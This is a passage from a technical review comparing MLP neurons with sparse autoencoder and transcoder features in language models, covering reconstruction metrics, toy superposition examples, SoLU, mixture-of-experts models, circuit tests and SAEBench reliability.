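O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two or more features can be active at once and the dictionary is overcomplete, an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

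To see how much this matters on real activations, O'Neill and colleagues trained two other encoders on the same GPT-2 data: an MLP with a hidden layer, and an iterative method that took 100 steps to find the codes for each batch. They also had a language model describe 500 features of each kind and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Median description score (0 to 1) |
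|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass (SAE) | 6.1% | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 5.5% | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 7.0% | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder beat the SAE on all three measures, although more of its features were dead (22%, compared with 11%). The iterative method is harder to judge. It used about half as many features but had a larger error. Its L0 also depends on a cutoff, because none of the entries it produced were exactly zero, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for data on this scale.

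A weak encoder can also lead to a worse dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this on artificial data by keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver. The result was still worse than training with FISTA from the start, evidently because the SAE had learned worse directions that better codes couldn't make up for.

Anthropic's researchers chose this simple encoder after trying several classic methods. Part of the reason was scale, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) still lists sparse coding for tens of millions of features as an open problem. The researchers were also concerned that a stronger method might find features in the activations that the model can't access. A layer reads its input with a linear map and a nonlinearity, much as an SAE does, and doesn't solve NP-hard problems.

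O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activations come from many attention and MLP layers. The toy example gives their view some support. Computing $|x|$ takes two ReLUs, so a layer that combines several neurons could read a feature that a single SAE unit misses. That makes an MLP encoder with a modest hidden layer easier to justify than a solver that takes 100 steps. But neither argument shows which features a particular model reads, which would require experiments on that model.

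### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but its input and its target are different vectors, the MLP's input and output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The sparsity penalty, TopK and JumpReLU work as before, and L0 is again up to the trainer.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in different layers affect one another. If feature $i$ in one layer has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$, then feature $i$ directly adds $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the pre-activation of feature $j$. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once, and only $f_i$ varies with the token. With SAEs, the same path would run through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the connection's strength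 would change from token to token. The formula leaves out effects that pass through attention or other layers, and it describes the original model only as well as the transcoders approximate it.

A transcoder's task should be harder than an SAE's, because the transcoder must predict the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE on the output receives the answer as its input. In one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that an SAE explained 70% of the variance and a transcoder 64%. Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper that introduced transcoders to language models found them as good as SAEs or better at the same sparsity on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, while the developers of the first Gemma Scope collection found them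 strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each group may have tuned its own preferred method more carefully.

### Scoring a dictionary

There are two main ways to measure what a dictionary loses. The first is the *fraction of variance unexplained*. Over many tokens $t$, with $\bar{x}$ as the average vector,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. For a transcoder, $x_t$ is the MLP's true output.

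The second approach measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model, replace the original vector with $\hat{x}$, and let the later layers continue from there. If $P$ is the original probability distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the new one, the *KL divergence* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the replacement and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after it, the KL divergence is about 0.085.

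Many papers report *loss recovered* instead, which compares the increase in loss caused by using the dictionary with the increase caused by removing the vector. The score depends heavily on what replaces the removed vector. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.1 with the dictionary and 5.0 when zeros replace the vector. The dictionary then avoids 95% of the increase that zeros cause, so it scores 95%. If replacing the vector with its average gives a loss of only 3.5, the same dictionary scores 80%.

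FVU and KL divergence can give different results because a high-variance direction may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around one such direction. Scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. A second SAE, trained to match the model's predictions and its later activations, used two features for the same cluster. At the same L0, SAEs trained this way caused less than 45% as much extra loss as standard SAEs.

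Matching predictions isn't sufficient either. SAEs trained only on the final output learned different features from one run to the next, and the later layers reached similar predictions through different computations. A low KL divergence shows that the replacement preserved the model's predictions, but not necessarily the computation behind them.

### What the neurons are competing with

Neurons fit into this picture in two ways, depending on where the researcher trains the SAE.

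If the SAE takes the hidden activations as input, the neurons form a basis of its input space. Anthropic's researchers used SAEs this way, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The neuron coordinates reproduce each hidden vector exactly, so the SAE is worthwhile only if its features are enough of an improvement on the neurons to justify the error it introduces, either because fewer are active per token or because they are easier to understand.

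If the SAE takes the MLP's output as its input, the neurons' output weight vectors form an alternative dictionary, with about four times as many vectors as the output has dimensions. The neurons' activations are then only one of many sets of coefficients on these vectors that would produce the same output.

The network's own activations also aren't the sparsest way to describe a layer's output. Gemma 3 4B needs about 4,240 active neurons per layer to keep 99% of its accuracy. But the output has only 2,560 dimensions, so if the neurons' write directions span the space, 2,560 of them are enough to reproduce any output exactly. A solver that can set the strengths freely could therefore use fewer of these directions than the network does. The network has to compute all its activations from the input in one pass, and its ordinary training doesn't reward it for using as few neurons as possible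 to describe the output.

Comparing neurons with SAEs at low L0 requires discarding all but the most active neurons. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active on each token, these explained 16% of the output's variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 24% in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs for the same layers explained 70% and 59%. The test favours the SAEs. Ye and colleagues used existing SAEs, which had been trained to reconstruct outputs from a few features, and did not match their L0 to ten. The neurons had been trained alongside thousands of others that the test removed.

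Transcoder features are the closest dictionary counterpart to neurons, because both take the MLP's input and build its output from write directions. A comparison can therefore keep the task fixed and vary only the directions, the number of units and the rule for which units are active.

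## How neuron sparsity and dictionary sparsity come apart

An activation vector can have few active dictionary features and many active neurons, or the other way round. A layer with four neurons is enough to show both.

### Four neurons, six features

Suppose the layer represents six features, one for each pair of neurons. Each feature writes equally to the two neurons in its pair:

$$d_{12} = (1,1,0,0), \quad d_{13} = (1,0,1,0), \quad d_{14} = (1,0,0,1)$$
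$$d_{23} = (0,1,1,0), \quad d_{24} = (0,1,0,1), \quad d_{34} = (0,0,1,1)$$

When one feature is active, two of the four neurons are active, so the neurons are 50% sparse. Five of the six dictionary entries are zero, a sparsity of 83%. Every neuron is polysemantic because it is active for three different features. If we know only that neuron 1 is active, the active feature could be any of its three.

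Later layers can still make use of these features. If $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the neurons' activations, a later neuron can read the strength of $d_{12}$ as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\right)$$

When $d_{12}$ is active with strength 3, the activations are (3, 3, 0, 0) and the result is 3. When any other single feature is active, the result is 0. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes that networks compute Boolean expressions in a similar way, where each feature has its own code across several neurons and the codes share neurons.

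Things get harder when two features are active. If they have a neuron in common, as $d_{12}$ and $d_{13}$ do, their sum is (2, 1, 1, 0). No other two features can produce this vector, and formulas like the one above recover both strengths. But if they have no neuron in common,

$$d_{12} + d_{34} = d_{13} + d_{24} = d_{14} + d_{23} = (1,1,1,1)$$

Three different pairs of features give the same vector, so the activations don't determine which pair was present. (All six formulas return zero.) This agrees with the uniqueness bound. Two features that share a neuron have a cosine similarity of ½, so the bound is 1.5 and guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active entry. The ambiguity requires equal strengths. For example, $2d_{12} + d_{34}$ gives (2, 2, 1, 1), which has no other code with two active entries.

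Now suppose that only neuron 1 is active. This is as sparse as the neurons can be without all being off, but the dictionary needs three entries to produce the vector, one of them negative:

$$(1,0,0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}d_{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{13} - \tfrac{1}{2}d_{23}$$

An SAE doesn't allow negative entries, so with these six directions it can only approximate the vector. The best approximation misses 50% of the squared length with one entry, 33% with two, and 25% with three or more.

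The same reasoning can reconcile Gemma 3 4B's roughly 4,240 active neurons per layer with dictionary codes of about 50 features. Suppose 50 features are active and each writes to a random 1% of the neurons. The chance that all 50 miss a given neuron is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, so about 40% of the layer's 10,240 neurons, or roughly 4,050, are active. The two counts are therefore compatible, but the 1% is an invented figure, so the close match isn't evidence that the model works like this.

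### The four combinations

Neuron activations and dictionary codes can each be sparse or dense, in any combination. The vectors below use the six features above. In the top left cell, the dictionary also has a seventh entry that points along neuron 1.

| | Few active dictionary entries | Many active dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| **Few active neurons** | (1, 0, 0, 0): one neuron, one entry | (1, 0, 0, 0): one neuron, three entries |
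| **Many active neurons** | (2, 2, 1, 1): four neurons, two entries | (2, 1, 1, 1): four neurons, four entries |

The two cells in the top row contain the same vector but use different dictionaries. The vector in the bottom right is $d_{14} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{13} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{23}$, and no code with fewer than four nonzero entries produces it.

Some features in Gemma 3 4B respond at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps the model predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight clear examples from a transcoder and found that seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron. These seven are sparse in both descriptions, since each needs only one neuron or one transcoder unit when it is active.

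A concept can be represented sparsely in a dictionary but spread across many neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a dictionary feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script, and the one that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of the 512 neurons, whereas a random direction of the same length would have about 12 that large. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature is partly represented by lower activations in those neurons.

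Neuron activity can be sparse while the dictionary code is dense. This happens when a single neuron is active but has no dictionary entry of its own, so several entries are needed to represent it. This is probably uncommon in well-trained dictionaries, because if a neuron often fires alone, giving it an entry reduces both the error and the number of active features.

Activations can also be dense in both senses. Gaussian noise passed through a ReLU leaves about half the neurons active, and no dictionary of practical size can represent it accurately with only a few features. A network with random weights isn't a clean example, because some of the sparse structure of text evidently survives in it. When Anthropic's researchers shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result, many of the SAE's features fired on just one particular token.

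### One concept per neuron

One way to address polysemantic neurons might be to train the network so that very few neurons can be active at once. In the toy layer, each of the six features needs two active neurons, so a limit of one would rule out all six in their current form.

Anthropic's researchers tried this, going as far as *one-hot* activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. This rules out superposition because feature directions can no longer partly overlap, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper describes these runs only briefly and gives no scores for them, so its case depends mostly on the accompanying argument.

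The argument uses a layer with a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present on each token, and it determines the next token. The loss is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on a quarter of tokens and has to choose among three possibilities on the rest. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
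- If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to choose between two possibilities. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the better predictions. In general, if the neuron fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the loss is

$$\ln 4 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This loss depends only on how often the neuron fires, not on whether the features it fires for have anything in common, and it is lowest at $p = ½$. A neuron would therefore fire only for a single feature if that feature were present on half of all tokens. For example, if A has a frequency of ½ and the others ⅙ each, firing only on A gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on A and one other. But most features in text are much rarer. Anthropic's researchers put the typical frequency of their dictionary features between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A neuron reserved for such a feature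 would give the rest of the network very little information on most tokens.

### Two premises

The first premise is that the model is trained with cross-entropy loss. With squared error, the two arrangements can tie. Suppose the model has to output four numbers, with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires only on A, the squared error is 0 on a quarter of tokens and ⅔ on the rest, which averages ½. If it fires on A and B, the error is ½ on every token. Anthropic's researchers note that squared error can even favour the monosemantic arrangement when some features matter more than others.

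Language models train on cross-entropy and SAEs on squared error, so a limit on active units could work better in a dictionary than in the network itself. Even in a dictionary, the limit doesn't guarantee that units represent single concepts. Mencattini and colleagues' small autoencoder went from representing single concepts to representing mixtures while training on squared error.

The second premise is that there are more features than neurons. With four one-hot neurons, each feature in the example could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. In practice, a one-hot layer runs out of neurons quickly, because its single active neuron has to represent everything relevant about the token. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so a one-hot layer would need 1,024 neurons to represent them, while an ordinary layer could do it with ten.

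A limit of several active neurons is far less restrictive than a limit of one, which may be why it made neurons easier to describe in Korznikov and colleagues' model. The one-hot argument is strongest when only one neuron can be active and shouldn't be extended to every sparse network.

Having enough neurons doesn't guarantee that each will be monosemantic. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. The random starting weights can, by chance, push several features towards the same neuron, and pressure towards sparsity, which was supposed to separate them, can then keep them there.

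Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, steered the training of small models towards a different solution, which made them more monosemantic without increasing the loss. Adding neurons also helped. However, according to Anthropic's later paper, follow-up work on more realistic tasks suggested that the equal loss was a peculiarity of the original task. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) takes a more general approach, treating a layer's dimensions as limited capacity to be divided among features. It finds that features share neurons only when giving each of them a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. On this account, whether features share neurons depends on the loss function and the data, as well as on how many neurons can be active.

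### What SoLU hid

SoLU shrinks spread-out vectors more than concentrated ones, which encourages sparsity without limiting how many neurons can be active. With SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons rose from 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise quickly.

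The test measured whether an evaluator could quickly recognize what made a neuron fire strongly. For each of 60 neurons per model, an evaluator spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this method, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to others when weakly active. The 60% therefore shows that SoLU made strong activations more consistent, but not that each neuron represents a single concept.

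The extra normalisation step, LayerNorm, is another reason for caution. In the toy layer, the vector for neuron 1 alone, (2, 0, 0, 0), has length 2, as does the feature $d_{12}$ when rescaled to (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0).

| | Neuron 1 alone | Feature $d_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length before SoLU | 2 | 2 |
| Length after SoLU | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

The evaluators looked at activations from before LayerNorm, where the shared feature is a little over half as large as the other feature, but after LayerNorm both features reach the rest of the network at equal strength.

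To see whether real models use this loophole, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. The weak activations included many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm than before, as we would expect if small activations carried features spread over several neurons. The check was informal and the researcher was not blinded, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits with SoLU models performing much worse without LayerNorm.

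A model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the model with both. So at least some of the improvement in interpretability may not have come from SoLU making activations sparser.

### Newer sparse models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest entries in the hidden states that most layers pass on. The idea is the same as for MLP neurons. They measured each unit's selectivity by the entropy of its activation across the vocabulary, which is low if only a few tokens activate the unit. The entropy was 6–7, compared with roughly 8–9.5 in most layers of an ordinary model.

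Much of this drop could occur even if the units became no more meaningful. With 64 of 1,024 units active, the average unit fires on about one token in 16. If a unit responded to an arbitrary sixteenth of the tokens, its entropy would still fall by about ln 16, or 2.8. Intervening on individual units gives better evidence of meaning. For example, raising the activation of one unit made the model write more about work.

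The limit also worsened performance. In the 24-layer model of this width, perplexity on held-out text rose from 11.76 to 14.96. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31%, where guessing would give about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as largely on par with the ordinary model, which is true of some of their tests but not of ARC-Easy.

*Mixture-of-experts* models impose sparsity on blocks of neurons. They divide the MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that toy models became more monosemantic as a smaller share of experts was active. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models by trying to detect each of 58 concepts, such as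 parts of speech or elements of code, from a single neuron's activation. This worked better in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, and better still with sparser routing. OLMoE, which uses one billion parameters per token, did better than the ordinary OLMo model with seven billion.

There are two problems with reading this as evidence of one concept per neuron. The test measures whether some neuron detects a concept well, not whether that neuron also responds to other things. And Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If a router sent the toy layer only tokens with $d_{12}$ or $d_{34}$, neuron 1 would separate the two perfectly, even though it would also respond to $d_{13}$ and $d_{14}$ on other tokens. It seems fair not to count those other tokens, since the expert never processes them, but then the neuron is monosemantic partly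 because of the router.

### How learned features spread over neurons

The Arabic feature could be unusual, since Anthropic's researchers chose it partly because it was easy to analyse. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, measured how features in general spread over neurons. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on another one-layer model, with 2,048 GELU neurons. For each feature, he squared the decoder's coefficients and calculated what share of the total came from the largest and what share came from the next nine.

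| Type of feature | Definition | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Top ten neurons have less than 35% of the total | 92.1% |
| One neuron | Top neuron has more than 35%, the next nine less than 10% | 3.9% |
| A few neurons | Everything else | 4.0% |

The features in the toy layer would fall in the last group. Nanda had expected many more features like these because only a few neurons fire strongly on any one input, so learning small groups of neurons seemed like an easy way to reduce the error.

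A feature can count as dense here and still be far from random. In a random direction, the top ten of 2,048 neurons would have only about 5% of the total, while a feature with 30% would still count as dense. Nanda also found that the kurtosis of the coefficients was higher than for random directions in almost every feature. The neuron basis is therefore privileged in this model, even though few features align with single neurons.

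There are other reasons to be cautious about the 92% figure. It leaves out about 60% of the dictionary, a cluster of features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and seemed uninterpretable. Nanda also couldn't rule out that the SAE had added noise to directions that were really much sparser. The model's MLP projects 2,048 neurons down to 512 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden activations have no effect on its output. An SAE trained on those activations has to reproduce every dimension, so some of the spread over neurons may be in directions that don't affect the rest of the model.

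Anthropic's researchers tested whether such features are easier to understand than neurons. One of them scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Unlike the SoLU evaluators, he saw examples of weak activations as well as strong ones. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

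They also had the language model Claude describe each unit and use the description to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude also predicted activations better for features than for neurons, but that result is weaker evidence because features from the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score on that test than those from the trained model. This was mainly because so many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token and were trivial to describe. The test of effects on the output doesn't have this weakness, since the shuffled model's features scored around 50%.

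In these two small models, most learned features were spread over many neurons, and in Anthropic's model the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Results on later models differ. Arora and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features matching a single neuron account for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but very few in early layers.

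The studies disagree partly because they count differently. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, features that match a neuron are only about 6% of the dictionary, not far from Nanda's 3.9%, but they fire so often that they make up 58% of activations. The results also aren't directly comparable because Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders in deeper, gated models.

Even in these later models, some concepts are spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none that is specific to red. The transcoder's features for the same layer each combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red.

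## Neurons and learned features compared on the same tests

Counting active units doesn't show which ones the model needs for a particular task. Many studies that compare neurons with learned features therefore use a third notion of sparsity, in which few units matter for a given behaviour.

### Active units and important units

Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are" after "The parent". A neuron that is equally active after "The parent" and "The parents" can't help with the choice, however strongly it fires. A neuron that fires only on plural subjects helps even though it is off here, because its activity would have favoured "are".

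Some neurons in real models are active regardless of the task. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct handled several tasks, the same 12 neurons appeared in every data set and at many token positions. They seemed to carry no information about any particular task, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

Learned features can also be active without mattering much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary with about a hundred active features per token. When they mapped how these features led to a particular output, they could typically remove 90% of the map's nodes and lose only 20% of the behaviour it explained.

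A *circuit* is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. To test one, researchers *ablate* units, often by fixing each at its average activation over a data set. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Two measures then describe a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

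Here $m(C)$ is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ with every unit ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 4, and ablating everything lowers this to 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.3, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is 0.2. The ideal faithfulness is 1, but the ideal completeness is 0, so lower completeness scores are better.

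### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they selected units using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

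To rank the units, they first used *integrated gradients*. This method takes the difference between a unit's activations on the two sentences and multiplies it by the average effect of a small change in that activation, measured at ten points between the two values. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring units.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. We would expect this if a few neurons carry the relevant information. Each neuron's write direction is spread over the 4,096 coordinates, so capturing even one neuron's contribution can take many of them.

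The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features, but the gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. For each input, RelP treats the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step and the scaling factor inside SiLU as constants. The only nonlinear step left is the product in the gated MLP. If its two factors are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step.

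With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at every token position. SAEs on the MLP output improved only slightly with the new method, so neurons caught up with them. *RelP* (2025), which named the method, also reports more faithful neuron circuits on this task. A circuit's size evidently depends on how well the method ranks the units, so the smallest circuit found so far is only an upper limit on how many units the task requires.

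Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the model needs in general. At the critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured, Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 6,900 neurons active in each layer, or about 220,000 in total. But their measure covers a range of benchmarks and sets the other activations to zero. In the agreement test, the ablated neurons keep their average activations, so they still provide whatever information the test sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons only have to account for the choice between singular and plural.

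The result doesn't depend entirely on this kind of ablation. When the researchers selected units without using paired sentences, neurons gave the smallest circuits whether ablated units were replaced with averages or zeros. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with paired sentences and integrated gradients, neurons came close to the SAEs but didn't clearly match them.

The important neurons in a circuit can be hard to understand even when there are few of them. One neuron in the circuit is easy to interpret because it responds to plural nouns in several languages. But the automatically generated description of another, the fourth most important at the subject noun in one sentence pattern, mentions chemical production processes for positive activations and French words such as "pourrait" and "va" for negative ones. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000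 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They had more success reading a circuit for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Tracing identified 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Because they picked the neurons by hand, this is weaker evidence about neurons in general, but the interventions do show that these neurons affect the answer in the expected way.

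### Why dictionaries did better in earlier comparisons

Samuel Marks and colleagues had used the same agreement test in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to compare learned features with neurons. Their feature circuits had fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). That is about the size of the neuron circuit in Llama, though the comparison is only approximate because the models differ.

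If the "neurons" in that comparison were really coordinates of the MLP output, as Arora and colleagues say of earlier work, we can learn little from the results about the neurons inside the MLP. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also reports that crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. That result would be less surprising if the neurons were output coordinates, since we wouldn't expect such arbitrary coordinates to be interpretable.

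Ameisen and colleagues used real neurons but selected them by activation, zeroing every neuron below a threshold and checking how often the model still made its original prediction. They compared the neurons with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP. The largest transcoder, trained on an 18-layer model, reproduced the original top prediction on about 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts, and neurons did worse at comparable sparsity.

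This comparison measures something different from Arora and colleagues' test. It keeps the most active neurons, which aren't necessarily the most important ones for the prediction, and deletes the rest in every layer at once. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the more direct test of applying their own tracing method to neurons instead of features. Ameisen and colleagues do say that the method can be used with MLP neurons and still give useful insights.

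### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

A circuit test covers one behaviour at a time. For a broader comparison, Ye and colleagues ran neurons through a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, had put together for sparse autoencoders. Four of them need some explanation:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a handful of units.
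- **Absorption** occurs when a feature for a general concept stops firing on some examples because a more specific feature has taken them over. A feature for words that start with S might fail on a few particular words.
- **Automated interpretability** has a language model describe a unit and then predict from the description which passages activate it.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the units most closely tied to gender.

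Ye and colleagues tested all the neurons in a layer, and separately the ten with the largest activations on each token. They also tested the neurons of a randomly initialized model, which has learned nothing. These are the scores for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
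| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| SCR | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features. Their scores are close, but the random model's are close too, so the differences are clearer when measured from that baseline. On sparse probing, the full set of neurons scores about 60% of the way from the random model to the SAE. On automated interpretability, it scores only 30% of the way, while the ten strongest neurons score 90% of the way. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern on automated interpretability, with 0.817 for the SAE, 0.807 for the ten strongest neurons, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.656 for the random model.

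Strong neuron activations are about as easy to describe as SAE features, but keeping only ten of them loses most of the layer's output. Using all the neurons recovers the whole output but includes many weak activations that are harder to describe. The SAE does fairly well on both ease of description and recovery of the output, which is the best evidence for dictionaries in this table.

The neurons' perfect absorption score is weak evidence in their favor. Absorption requires a general feature that has lost some of its examples to a more specific one, so a model that has learned nothing has no absorption and also scores close to zero.

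One author also rated 200 units, 50 of each kind, based on the passages that activated them most, and found a clear pattern in 27 of the transcoder features, 18 of the units from the ten-strongest set, 15 of the SAE features and 14 of the ordinary neurons. Much of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to something superficial, such as a particular word. For more abstract concepts, the counts ranged only from 8 to 11. The ratings were meant to be blind, but the rater could pick out the ordinary neurons 86% of the time from the size and variability of their activations.

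### Noise in the benchmark

Some of the differences in the table may be too small to mean anything. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as real.

For automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016. The SAE's lead over the full set of neurons (0.072) is well above this, but its lead over the ten strongest neurons (0.010) is below it. For sparse probing, the threshold was 0.012 with five units and 0.035 with one. The SAE's lead of 0.019 over all neurons falls between these, so it may or may not be meaningful. These thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide to Ye and colleagues' results.

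SCR has a more serious problem. With some settings, its scores fell as SAEs trained. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data whose true features he knew. When SCR switched off a large number of features, its scores were negatively correlated with how well the SAEs had recovered the true ones. He recommends against using SCR. The SAE's largest relative lead over the full set of neurons, about fourfold, is on SCR, so that lead deserves the least weight of any in the table.

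The most reliable test in the audit was a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 data sets instead of 5, but even it distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so a tie between neurons and an SAE doesn't mean that either is the best method.

### Replacing an MLP with its strongest neurons

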